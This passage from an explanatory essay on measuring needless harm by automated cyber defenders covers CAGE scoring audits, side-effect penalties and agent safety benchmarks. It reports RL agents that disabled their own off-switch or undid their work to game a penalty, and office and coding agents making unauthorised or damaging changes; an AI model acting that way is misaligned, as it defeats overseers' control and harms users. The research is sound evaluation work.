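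The same reasoning applies within a group of similar machines. If half of the defender's alarms on laptops had a 0.70% chance of being real and the other half 0.08%, the average would still be 0.39%, but every isolation in the second half would lose money. An evaluator who looks only at the overall gain would miss this.

### How the CAGE challenges score a defender

The CAGE Challenges are public competitions for automated defenders on simulated networks. TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, runs them. Many entrants train their defenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. The defender starts at zero and loses points when things go wrong, so its score is the sum of its losses, a measure of the kind that Lee and colleagues proposed.

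Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, describe the penalties in the second challenge, CAGE 2. The defender loses between 0.1 and 1 point when the attacker gains administrator access to a computer, depending on the computer's importance, and 10 points when the attacker disrupts a critical server. It also loses 1 point each time it uses Restore, which wipes and rebuilds a computer, because this disrupts the computer's users. Ten Restores therefore lose the defender as many points as one disruption of a critical server, whether or not the restored computers were compromised.

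TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* sets its penalties in more detail. Five defenders protect a military base whose computers all have simulated users. The team loses points when a user cannot work or reach a service, as well as when the attacker disrupts something. It usually loses 1 point for a failed piece of work, but it loses 10 in the part of the network running the current mission, the same as for a disruption by the attacker there. A Restore takes five steps, and a user who tries to work on that computer in the meantime will fail. The users' normal activity also sets off false alerts about 1% of the time, which can lead the defenders to restore clean computers.

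The simulator's code also deducts one point for every Restore, a penalty that the published reward tables do not list. A comment in the code describes it as a flat penalty for the computer's downtime. But the team also loses points when users cannot work during that downtime, so CAGE 4 can penalize the same harm twice.

### The audit of CAGE 4

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (November 2026), Rice, Park and Kwasinski audited this scoring. They reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, two defenders with public code that other researchers use as reference points. In the main comparison, KEEP lost 187 points per 500-step episode, while a defender that did nothing lost 6,593.

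KEEP made 77.1 Restores per episode, about 35 on compromised computers (45.6%) and 42 on clean ones. This was better than choosing at random, because at any moment attackers held only 18.9% of the computers it could restore. KEEP also made 102.6 Removes per episode, and only 24.1% of them were on compromised computers. Remove is a milder action that stops malicious processes and has no penalty. KEEP may be less selective with Removes because they are unpenalized, but the audit did not test this.

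The one-point penalty made up 41.4% of KEEP's loss. More than half of that penalty came from restoring clean computers, so needless Restores accounted for about 22% of the total loss, before counting any work users lost.

The charge for Restores also accounts for most of the difference between the two reference defenders. H-MARL Expert lost 51 fewer points than KEEP, 40 of them because it made about half as many Restores. Without the charge, the same behavior would leave a gap of about 11 points. Someone who read only the scores would probably conclude that H-MARL Expert was much better at stopping attackers.

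Some of the penalties were for Restores that never happened. While a defender is busy with one action, the simulator discards any new action without reporting an error, but it still penalizes a discarded Restore. Both reference defenders avoid this by checking whether they are busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check, it requested 146 extra Restores per episode, none of which ran. It took the same actions on the network at every step of all 100 episodes, yet its loss rose from 136 to 282 points. The simulated users were no worse off, so those 146 points did not measure harm.

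The audit also shows that a defender can restore more accurately without improving its total. Rice and colleagues let a rule with access to the attackers' locations override many of KEEP's decisions. The share of Restores that hit compromised computers rose to 65.2%. Before the charge for Restores was deducted, the combination scored 31 points better than KEEP alone. But it also ran more Restores, which added 37 points in charges, so it finished slightly behind, by a margin that could be due to chance. Whether the extra Restores were worth making depends entirely on whether one point is the right charge.

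Scores also vary widely from run to run. KEEP calculates a probability for each possible action and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random events in the network but not KEEP's choices, which account for 88.9% of the variation in its score between episodes. Two runs of the same defender on the same 100 episodes differed by as much as 14.9 points. The top two entries on the official leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, we can't tell from the leaderboard which is better.

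The audit covers two defenders in one simulator, so the 42 needless Restores do not show how often a commercial product wipes uncompromised machines. CAGE 4 also always has an active attacker, whereas CAGE 2 included one that did nothing.

### Are the prices arbitrary?

Critics of pricing object that nobody knows why a Restore should carry a penalty of one point rather than three. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) warn that detailed scoring schemes create "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences" between the state of a network and the actions of its defender. Lee and colleagues similarly wrote that attempts to quantify every factor usually mislead, because some factors do not reduce to dollars or probabilities. They recommended estimating relative sizes instead.

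This pricing can become circular, with the price chosen to fit a decision already made. Suppose a company has decided not to respond to scans, and has given a scan a damage cost of 2. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the response a higher cost, say 20, so that the rule produces the decision the company wanted.

Prices can also change how serious an attack looks. In *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) scored five defenders on a modified version of CAGE 2. They multiplied the number of successful disruptions of each server by a cost for that server and a weight for the type of harm. When they doubled the cost of disrupting the login server, the same attack looked less severe for two of the defenders, because those two had protected that server well and the other servers now counted for relatively less.

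However, the best defender stayed the best under all three sets of prices that they tried. It suffered 2 disruptions per episode on average, against 29 for the runner-up and 964 for a defender that only watched. No reasonable choice of weights would reverse a gap that large. (These scores cover only the attacker's disruptions, so they do not show whether the ranking would survive a charge for the defenders' own actions.)

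An evaluator can therefore try a range of prices and report where the conclusion changes. The office's defender, without the expensive servers, is worth having if stopping one compromise saves more than about 254 isolations cost. If an isolation costs $25, the defender saves money overall whenever a compromise would cost more than about $6,300, so the company does not need to know whether a compromise would cost $10,000 or $50,000. If a compromise would cost $20,000, the defender stops saving money once an isolation costs more than $79, which it easily could at a company whose staff bill clients by the hour.

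Refusing to set prices does not avoid the problem either. An evaluator who counts wrong interventions in effect gives every needless intervention the same price and every warranted one a price of zero. These prices are as arbitrary as one point for a Restore, and they are harder to notice.

The objection is stronger when the penalties are used to train the defender. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks trained the CAGE 2 winner's design under altered penalties and scored the resulting defenders on the original ones. Against an attacker that had to explore the network, the defender trained on the original penalties lost 17.0 points over 100 steps. Multiplying the larger penalties by ten and leaving the smallest unchanged raised the loss to 42.2. Dividing every penalty by ten raised it to 43.7, even though this keeps the penalties in the same proportion. Some of the drop in performance must therefore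 come from how the learning algorithm handles very small or large numbers. Against an attacker that already knew the network's layout, none of the changes made a significant difference.

A defender can also learn restraint without being penalized for its actions. In 2026, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis trained defenders under five reward schemes on simulated networks of 2 to 50 computers and judged them by how many computers the attacker compromised. The best scheme gave a point when no computer was compromised and took one away when all of them were. The scheme that penalized both compromised computers and the defender's actions came fourth. Some of the defenders trained without penalties for their actions still made sparing use of the actions that such penalties are meant to discourage.

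*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) reports exceptions to the advantage of simple rewards. On networks of ten or more computers, a scheme that took away a point for each compromised computer did better when the defender moved before the attacker and could not place decoys. The defender's restraint may also depend on the simulator. A defender that can take only one action per turn wastes the turn if it restores a clean computer, so the limit discourages needless Restores even when they carry no penalty. A real defender that can isolate 50 laptops at once does not have this limit.

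These results are about how to train a defender, though, and an evaluator can price its behaviour afterwards however it was trained. Testing a defender trained without prices is fairer, because it has had no chance to learn to exploit them.

### One total for two kinds of loss

A single total can hide over-reaction even if every price in it is right. We can see this by comparing the office's defender with one that catches only 65% of compromises but never isolates a clean computer, again with every isolation priced at $25.

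| | Attack cost a day | Defence cost a day | Total a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, isolates 24 clean computers a day | $100 | $602 | $702 |
| Catches 65%, isolates no clean computers | $700 | $2 | $702 |

The two defenders have the same total, so a company could not tell from it which one it was getting. The first defender interrupts two dozen people every day, and the second lets through seven times as many attacks. A company that has promised its customers uninterrupted service would prefer the second, while one that holds medical records might prefer the first.

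The problem is worse when attacks are severe. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against an attacker that focused on causing disruption. KEEP made about as many Restores as before, 74 per episode, but its total loss was six times as large, so the penalty for Restores fell from 41.4% of the loss to 6.6%. KEEP's treatment of clean computers would hardly affect an assessment of that test based only on the total loss.

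Supporters of pricing can answer this by reporting attack cost and defence cost separately alongside the total. Rice and colleagues did this for most of their comparisons, splitting each difference in score into the Restore charge and everything else. They found that an apparent difference in skill was mostly a difference in the number of Restores. Lee and colleagues also kept operational cost separate from the other two because they measured it in units they could not convert.

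Separate reporting takes very little extra work, since an evaluator has to calculate both figures to get the total. But defence cost still mixes needless interventions with warranted ones. In the office nearly all of it is needless, while in KEEP's case 35 of the 77 Restores hit computers that were compromised. To measure needless harm, an evaluator has to divide defence cost again, according to whether there was a threat. CAGE 4's evaluation script does not save that information, so Rice and colleagues had to build their own recorder. On a live network, some interventions will remain disputed, and their cost will not fit in either category.

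## The view that the defender should be compared with doing nothing

When no attacker is present, all the damage a defender does is needless, so an evaluator doesn't have to separate needless from warranted damage and only has to find out what the defender changed. The third approach does this by comparing what happened with the do-nothing baseline, which is what would have happened if the defender had taken no action.

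The best argument for this view is that nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. A list of penalties might cover disconnected laptops and wiped disks, but a defender can also interrupt a nightly backup or lock the only account that renews a website's security certificate. If the list omits these disruptions, the damage goes uncounted. A comparison with an undisturbed network would reveal the missing backup even if nobody had thought of backups beforehand, provided the evaluator's records cover them.

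Researchers in reinforcement learning study the same problem, and call changes that an agent causes but its task did not require "side effects". *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to eliminate a computer virus and should avoid deleting files unnecessarily. A designer could write one penalty for deleting files, another for changing permissions and so on, but could never cover every side effect this way. The paper proposes a single penalty for changing the world at all.

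### A penalty for departing from a baseline

At every step, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state that the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d gives the distance between these two states, and β sets how much that distance matters.

The penalty discourages damage without forbidding it. Even a modest penalty for breaking a vase will deter an agent that can cross the room by walking around it in a few extra seconds, but an agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for doing so is larger than the penalty. But β is difficult to set. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that designers often start with a high value and lower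 it until the agent behaves well, and that a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. An evaluator who only wants to measure disruption can avoid this problem by leaving out r and β and reporting d.

The choice of baseline matters more. Suppose a defender starts work at 9:00, isolates a laptop at 10:00 and blocks a website at noon. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines, which in this case would be as follows.

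| Baseline | What the evaluator compares the network with just after noon |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The network as it was at 9:00 |
| Inaction | The network as it would be now if the defender had done nothing since 9:00 |
| Stepwise inaction | The network as it would be now if the defender had isolated the laptop but not blocked the website |

### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines on simulated grids a few squares wide. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. If the baseline is the starting state, the diner eating the sushi counts as an irreversible departure from it, and the agent can avoid the penalty by knocking the sushi off. Agents with this baseline did so under two of the three deviation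 measures tested. Agents with either of the other baselines left the sushi alone, because the diner would have eaten it anyway. Knocking the sushi off is an example of interference, which means stopping something that would have happened by default and that the task gave no reason to stop.

A defender could interfere by blocking routine software updates. An update replaces old files, often for good, so a fully updated network differs greatly from its starting state. Training a defender with the starting-state baseline would therefore encourage it to block updates. Similarly, an evaluator who only compared the network before and after a trial would wrongly rate the product that blocked every update as the least disruptive. The inaction baseline instead compares the network with what it would have been if the defender had done nothing. The updates go ahead in that case, so blocking them counts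 as a change.

The inaction baseline has a different fault. In another grid, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every remaining step. Several versions of the agent collected the reward for lifting the vase off and then put it back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting.

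Suppose ransomware starts encrypting a file server and a defender stops it. If the defender had done nothing, the files would have been encrypted, so a defender penalized for departing from that outcome could reduce its penalty by letting the ransomware finish after collecting its reward. A commercial product not trained on this penalty would have no reason to do that, but the measurement would still be wrong because it would count saving the server as a large disruption.

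*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, which removes the incentive to offset. The agent is penalized for lifting the vase only at the moment it does so, and afterwards the intact vase is part of the baseline. But delayed damage becomes part of the baseline in the same way. If a defender revokes a password that the payroll program uses only at the end of the month, nothing visible changes that day. By the time payroll fails, the password has been gone for weeks, and doing nothing at that moment would not have prevented the failure.

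Researchers deal with this by running two simulations of the future, called inaction rollouts. One starts from the state after the action and the other from the state without it, and the agent stays idle from then on in both. Payroll fails only in the first simulation, so the defender is penalized for the failure when it revokes the password.

Even the stepwise baseline does not give an agent a reason to reverse its own actions before they cause damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind will blow through the open door and knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not the agent then shuts the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so it gains nothing by shutting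 the door. A defender that pauses the nightly backup to scan a disk would similarly have no reason to restart the backup.

For this reason the 2020 paper recommends running the baseline from the beginning and relying on the task reward to discourage the bad kind of offsetting. The designer would reward the agent for as long as the vase is intact, not only for lifting it. Lindner and colleagues object that a continuing reward also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and that many tasks have no clear finished state. They consider the problem unsolved. *Low impact agency*, a review from 2023, treats undoing a recent change as less of a concern than undoing an old one, since people may have made decisions that depend on the old one. If a defender reopened a network port an hour after closing it, probably nobody would be surprised, but after a year the company might have moved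 something private behind that port.

### How far is the network from the baseline?

An evaluator also needs a way to measure the distance between the current state s and the baseline s′. One way is to measure how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. R is γⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps, where γ is a discount slightly below 1, and 0 if there is no route. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(s; s′).

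This gives the maximum penalty of 1 to anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another hundred. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the world could be in and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1 ÷ number of states) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all states x.

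Suppose a small company runs email, payroll and a website. Each service can be on or off, which makes eight possible states. The company can switch one service per step, and the discount is 0.9. In the baseline, all three are on. A defender then permanently wipes payroll.

1. Payroll is on in four of the eight states. From the baseline they take 0, 1, 1 and 2 steps to reach, so their reachabilities add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 3.61.
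2. After the wipe the company can reach none of the four, a loss of 3.61.
3. The four states with payroll off have become easier to reach. The formula ignores gains, so they add nothing.
4. The score is 3.61 ÷ 8 = 0.451.

If the defender isolates payroll instead, and bringing it back takes two steps, each of the four states is two steps further away than before. Each state's reachability is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81, so the loss is 0.19 × 3.61 = 0.686 and the score is 0.686 ÷ 8 = 0.086. The wipe is about five times as bad as the isolation.

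Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility, asks how well the agent could still pursue various goals. Each goal is a reward function r, and V_r(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted. In the form Krakovna and colleagues use,

d(s; s′) = (1 ÷ number of goals) × Σ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|, summed over all goals r.

Suppose there are three goals, each worth one point for every step that a particular service is on. With the discount of 0.9, a service that stays on is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 points. A service that comes back after two steps is worth 8.1 points, and one that is wiped is worth nothing.

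| Action | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate payroll | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Wipe payroll | 1 | 0.45 | 3.33 |
| Wipe payroll and email | 1 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Wipe all three | 1 | 0.77 | 10 |

Under relative reachability, losing all three services counts as only 1.7 times as bad as losing one, whereas under attainable utility it counts as three times as bad. The company's owner would surely consider it more than three times as bad. Both measures also treat payroll on payday and the website at midnight as equally important. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, and a designer can do much the same in attainable utility by choosing the goals. Comparing the defender with doing nothing saves an evaluator from listing every way to do damage, but someone still has to decide how much each service matters,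 just as the hospital had to decide how many laptops its records server was worth.

Turner and colleagues found that even roughly chosen goals can make an agent careful. In one of their grids, five randomly generated goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. But that world was very small, and a randomly chosen goal on a company network might have nothing to do with payroll.

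The vertical bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalized for gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this so that an agent about to be switched off would not disable the switch. Disabling it preserves the agent's ability to pursue nearly any goal, which is a gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In their tests, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch. Staff also need to be able to stop a defender that is isolating the wrong machines. But the formula would also penalize a defender that happened to repair a broken backup.

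Lindner and colleagues describe a related problem in a chemical plant whose controller is penalized according to the mass of waste the plant releases. A kilogram of oxygen counts the same as a kilogram of poison, so the controller may choose a reaction that makes a little poison over one that makes a lot of oxygen. Counting changed files on a network has the same flaw, because a thousand temporary files would outweigh one customer database. To measure needless harm, it is better to count only changes that make somebody worse off and to report improvements separately.

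### Why the comparison suits a quiet network better than one under attack

A company buys a defender to change what would otherwise happen. During an attack, doing nothing may leave a server encrypted, and a good defender will produce a very different outcome. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), an overview of one design for such software, says that the agent's actions may harm a friendly computer and that this risk must be balanced against the losses from not acting. Comparing the defender with doing nothing during an attack combines the harm it causes with the losses it prevents.

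Doing nothing is also too easy to beat. In Rice and colleagues' audit, KEEP lost so much less than the idle defender that it would still have been better under any plausible penalty for its needless Restores. A defender could wipe every computer the attacker touched, and dozens of others, and still do better than the idle defender.

A stricter standard would compare the defender's response to an attack with the mildest response that would have worked. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a computer that a malicious update has enrolled in a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The options run from disconnecting the computer and ending the malicious program to wiping the disk, reinstalling everything and changing all the passwords. Any of these would probably be better than leaving the computer in the botnet, but they do very different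 amounts of damage. In 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans for various incidents, people tended to favour fast, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. However, their agreement was low (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so evaluators may struggle to agree on which response was right.

Without an attack there is no such argument, because the right response is to leave the network alone. The do-nothing outcome is an ordinary working day, and anything the defender makes worse is a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues explain in the 2020 paper that the baseline represents what happens by default rather than what is safe, and that bad outcomes in it do not count against the agent because the agent did not cause them. A disk failure that happens with or without the defender therefore cancels out of the comparison.

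The same paper has a similar formal test for interference, in which the designer removes the task reward and leaves only the reward for avoiding side effects. Let W_π be the total reward the agent can then expect from following policy π, and let π′ be the baseline policy of doing nothing. If any policy gives W_π > W_π′, the agent has an incentive to interfere, because it can gain by acting even though it has no task. Removing the attacker from a test network similarly removes the defender's reason to contain anything. A threat-free trial, however, measures the defender's actual behavior, including its mistakes, rather than the incentives its reward creates.

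Offsetting is also not a problem when there is no threat. It would be perverse for a defender to undo its rescue of a server during an attack, but on a quiet network it has rescued nothing, and we want it to undo mistakes such as isolating a laptop. The inaction baseline, run from the start of the trial, therefore suits a threat-free trial well. The evaluator should make the comparison throughout the day, not only at the end, because a laptop that was cut off from 10:00 to 10:30 looks untouched at 17:00.

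### The defender that helps on average

A defender can be better than doing nothing on average and still leave people worse off most of the time. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a definition that separates the two. Take an action a that does better on average than an alternative a′. The action harms somebody whenever that person's outcome is worse than it would have been under a′. The harm rate in a situation x is

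HR(x; a, a′) = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x),

where Y(a) is the outcome under action a.

In the office with 1,000 computers, running the defender gains the company an average of about $1,300 a day compared with leaving it idle. All of that gain comes from the 9.5% of days on which the defender stops a compromise. On the other days it costs the company about $600, so the harm rate is 90.5% and the harm averaged over all days is about $543 a day.

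Nobody can observe the same day both with and without the defender, but in a simulator an evaluator can replay the day both ways with the same random events. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a room where, one time in ten, a person walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and avoid breaking the vase on the others, so its behavior should be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with the average across occasions. They say it is unclear how to make this comparison outside a simulator.

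An older test bed, Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), compared distributions instead of single outcomes. Its levels contained patterns that grew and died by simple rules, some with random elements, so two runs would differ even if the agent did nothing. They sampled 1,000 states from a run without the agent's actions and 1,000 after the agent had finished, then measured the distance between the two sets. Between two runs without the agent's actions, the distance was about 10% of the average number of random cells. A company's ordinary days also differ, so an evaluator on a live network would need to observe many of them to know how much disruption happens without the defender.

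### What "nothing" means for a defender

It is not always obvious what an idle defender would do. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a motorway would crash if it did nothing. Some defenders sit in the path of network traffic and have to pass each message on. If one of those did nothing, the whole office would lose its connection, and blocking half the traffic would look like an improvement. The baseline for such a defender has to be passing everything on. Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest that a car's baseline could be to follow the road, but note that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task.

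An idle defender also differs from an absent one. Lindner and colleagues mention that an earlier proposal compared the world with one in which nobody had ever deployed the agent, because its presence alone can have effects. Security software that scans every file slows computers down even if it never isolates a computer. A comparison with a defender in watch-only mode leaves out this slowdown, because it is present on both sides. That helps someone who only wants to measure needless interventions, but it is a drawback for someone deciding whether to install the product.

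### Preventive hardening and delayed effects

Preventive hardening is the most difficult case for the claim that every harmful departure from doing nothing on a quiet network is a side effect. Suppose that during a week with no attacker, a defender makes all 1,000 employees of the office change their passwords. At five minutes each and $50 an hour, this costs the company about $4,170. Nobody would have broken in if the defender had done nothing, so the comparison shows only a loss. Many companies would still consider the change sensible, because an attacker might turn up next month with a list of old passwords.

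The comparison correctly counts the $4,170 as a cost, for which the company got nothing that week. But the comparison cannot show the benefit, which arises only if there is an attack. If each compromise costs $20,000, the change is worthwhile when it prevents more than about 0.21 compromises on average. An evaluator needs trials or records that include attackers to estimate how many it prevents.

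The claim therefore holds only for actions a defender takes because it judges that an attack is under way, such as isolating a computer or freezing an account. When there is no attack, that judgement is false and the action has no other justification. Hardening does not depend on such a judgement, so an evaluator should record the damage it causes separately. If the hardening is company policy anyway, the evaluator can apply it to the baseline as well, so that it does not affect the comparison.

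Responses can be difficult to separate from precautions. A defender may respond to a strange login by resetting that employee's password, then reset everyone else's as a precaution. If the login was harmless, the precaution rests on the same mistake as the response, and it would be fairer to count all the resets as needless.

Delayed effects are a more ordinary difficulty. If the trial ends on the 20th and payroll fails on the 31st, the trial doesn't count the failure against the defender that revoked the password. *Low impact agency* (2023) identifies the same weakness in baselines that cover only a fixed period, since they miss any later effect. To catch such failures, the evaluator can use the practical version of an inaction rollout, switching the defender off at the end of the trial and letting the network run past the next payday. Some damage will still appear too late to be measured,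 such as the loss of an archive that nobody needs until a lawsuit three years later.

### How evaluators apply the idea to current agents

Tests of current AI agents compare the agent's changes with what the user asked for, or run the same work with and without a defence. They rarely compute relative reachability, because a real computer has far too many possible states.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program extracts the changes the agent made, replays them on the original data to check whether the task was completed, and reports any that are not on the list as "collateral damage". For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling the whole series is unauthorised.

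The researchers ran 11 models through all the tasks. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that completed the task. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. A test of task completion alone would have rated DeepSeek V3.2 (87.6%) and GPT-5.4 (88.1%) almost equally, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

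Most of the 12.8% comes from 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Alice's email when Alice has sent two with the same subject. The agent should ask which one, so the list of authorised changes is empty and any change is a violation. These tasks also have no goal to check, so every run counts as a success. They account for roughly 190 of the 250 successful runs with unauthorised changes. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included unauthorised changes.

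The ambiguous tasks are more interesting for judging defenders because they use a pure do-nothing baseline. The agent sees something that seems to call for action, and the right response is to change nothing until it knows more. The models made a change in 38.8% of these runs, although they had been instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous. A threat-free trial could use the same rule, with an empty list of authorised containments. The 38.8% is not an estimate of how often a defender would isolate a clean computer, because the models were working as office assistants.

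SABench also shows how such a test can reward too much caution. An agent that always asked for confirmation would never make an unauthorised change, so SABench separately measures unnecessary questions. When three models were told to follow a confirmation policy, runs with unauthorised changes fell by 52–71%, but task completion fell by 13–17 percentage points. The test also measures whether a change was authorised, not how much harm it did, so a stray comment on an internal ticket counts the same as a confidential email to the wrong customer. However, SABench does report that about half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the organisation.

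*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents for damage they do while completing a task. In one of the 150 tasks, the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another and can safely run twice. Some agents made the second run safe by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked them to touch. One program checks whether the agent completed the task, and another checks for a particular kind of damage. Four leading agents completed 95.1% of tasks on average, but they completed only 37.0% safely and did the damage while completing 58.2%. The safest agent, GPT-5.6-Sol, completed 44.7% safely.

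These rates do not measure how often coding agents do damage in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues built the test by rewording harmless tasks, up to five times each, until a weaker agent completed the task and caused damage, and they kept only the tasks where this worked. Human reviewers also judged 4 of 25 sampled tasks invalid, for instance because the user might have expected the supposed damage. The result still shows that a check for completed work can miss a great deal of damage. The damage check can also miss damage, because it examines only the final state of the files. If an agent opens a private folder to everyone and closes it again before finishing, the check finds nothing. It would also miss the damage if a defender isolated a laptop for half an hour.

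The closest match to a threat-free trial comes from tests of defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes 97 tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and defines "benign utility" as the share of them an agent completes when nobody is attacking. A program checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts before and after each task to decide whether the agent succeeded. The difference in benign utility with and without a defence measures how much the defence impairs the agent when there is no attack.

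*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates this damage from AgentDojo's published runs on 76 of the tasks. The agent was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the figures are old, but they show how much defences can differ.

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack, out of 76 | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 67.1% |
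| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | 32 | 42.1% |
| A filter that selects the relevant tools before the agent starts | 53 | 69.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63 | 82.9% |

The classifier lost the user 19 completed tasks out of 51 when there was no attacker. Newer agents can lose a larger share. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a filter called PIGuard cut DeepSeek-v4-Pro's benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of at least 39% of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. Smaller differences may mean little. The gap of two tasks between the tool filter and no defence is well within the margin of error, and *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found signs, though not firm evidence, that merely renaming a tool can shift benign utility.

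With benign utility, nobody needs to decide in advance which disruptions to look for. If a defence stops the agent from paying a bill, the bill stays unpaid and the score falls, whatever the mechanism. But the score is a net figure, so gains on some tasks can hide losses on others. The tool filter's 53 completed tasks could be the original 51 plus two more, or 28 of the original 51 plus 25 others. In the second case, the filter spoiled 23 tasks that would have succeeded without it. The classifier spoiled between 19 and 44 tasks. To find the harm rate, an evaluator has to match the results task by task and repeat the runs, because an agent that fails a task on one attempt may complete it on the next with no defence involved.

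## Can a test without threats predict behaviour in service?

Evaluators need cases in which they know there was no threat, whether they count needless interventions, estimate the harm they do or compare the network with an undisturbed one. They often can't be sure of this on a live network, but they can in a threat-free trial, where the defender runs among normal activity with no attacker. However, the activity in the trial may be unlike the activity in service.

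### Running a trial

For the office with 1,000 computers, a trial could go as follows.

1. The evaluator builds a copy of the network from clean software, so that no intruder is already inside, and keeps outsiders off it.
2. Simulated staff open documents, mistype passwords and log in from hotels. Administrators create accounts, run scripts on many computers at once and move files in bulk. Backups run and patches install. Maintenance matters most here, because both of the mistaken responses that Kang and colleagues imagined began with it.
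3. The defender gets the same powers, settings and instructions that it will have in service, and its actions take effect. If it can only recommend isolating a server, the trial won't show what else stops working when the server goes offline.
4. The evaluator repeats the same activity from the same starting point, with the defender watching but unable to act. This second run is the do-nothing baseline.
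5. In both runs, the evaluator records what users could not do, such as logins that failed, files that would not open and jobs that never finished.
6. The difference between the two records is the needless harm.

The office's defender would isolate about 24 clean computers each day of the trial, for half an hour each. An evaluator who counts interventions would report 24 needless ones a day, and one who puts a price on them would report $600. An evaluator who compares the two runs would report 12 lost computer-hours a day, plus any trouble for people who depended on those machines.

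The record of lost service should not come from the defender's own logs. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, ran Microsoft Defender on an eight-computer test network against an automated attack tool. For one family of rules, Defender's event records list each process at most once an hour, so several blocks can appear as one. A rule against the theft of stored passwords fired 55 times, but mostly on ordinary Windows processes rather than the attack tool, so the count alone would overstate the rule's success.

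A trial's result may also go out of date. Defender recorded 111 blocks in one run and 991 in another against accounts it had contained, although the runs were two days apart and used the same settings. Alerts left over from earlier runs probably explain part of the gap, since the number was much lower once the researchers began clearing them. But Prinos and Brush concluded that some drift in the vendor's automated component was unavoidable. These runs included an attacker, so the blocks were not needless, but a vendor can just as easily change how a product behaves on a network with no threat. A company that relies on a trial would have to repeat it after major updates.

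### When the harmless activity is too easy

The CAGE 2 competition included a test with an idle attacker. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes three attackers, two that try to reach a critical server and one, called Sleep, that takes no hostile action. Each defender faced each attacker in 1,000 episodes at each of three lengths: 30, 50 and 100 steps. Sleep never compromises any machine, so a defender can lose points against it only by using Restore, and the defender's score is a count of needless Restores. Almost all the defenders scored a perfect 0. Kiely and colleagues took this to mean that the defenders recognised that Sleep posed no threat.

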